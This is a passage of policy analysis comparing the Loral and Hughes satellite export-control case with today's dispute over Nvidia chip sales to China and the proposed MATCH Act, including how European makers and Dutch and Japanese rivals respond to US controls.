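The politics of the Loral and Hughes case closely resemble those of Nvidia's, but the technology is less similar. In both cases, Commerce was the department more favourable to sales, the White House helped an executive's company during a criminal inquiry, and Congress turned to the defence bill. But Loral and Hughes got into trouble for giving advice, which nobody can take back, whereas chips wear out. The nearest equivalent in Nvidia's case is the claim that its engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, but the alleged help concerned chips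 Nvidia could lawfully sell at the time, and no one has charged the company with anything.

The stricter satellite rules also covered even minor parts, so European manufacturers began to sell satellites without any American components and launched some of them on Chinese rockets. Supporters of the present bills should take that result seriously. Congress let most commercial satellites return to Commerce's control in a law signed in January 2013, though it kept the ban on launching them from China. Nvidia does not yet have a rival outside China as strong as those European manufacturers. American makers of chipmaking machines have strong rivals in the Netherlands and Japan, which could take the sales that the Americans give up if the Dutch and Japanese governments refuse to go along with the MATCH Act.
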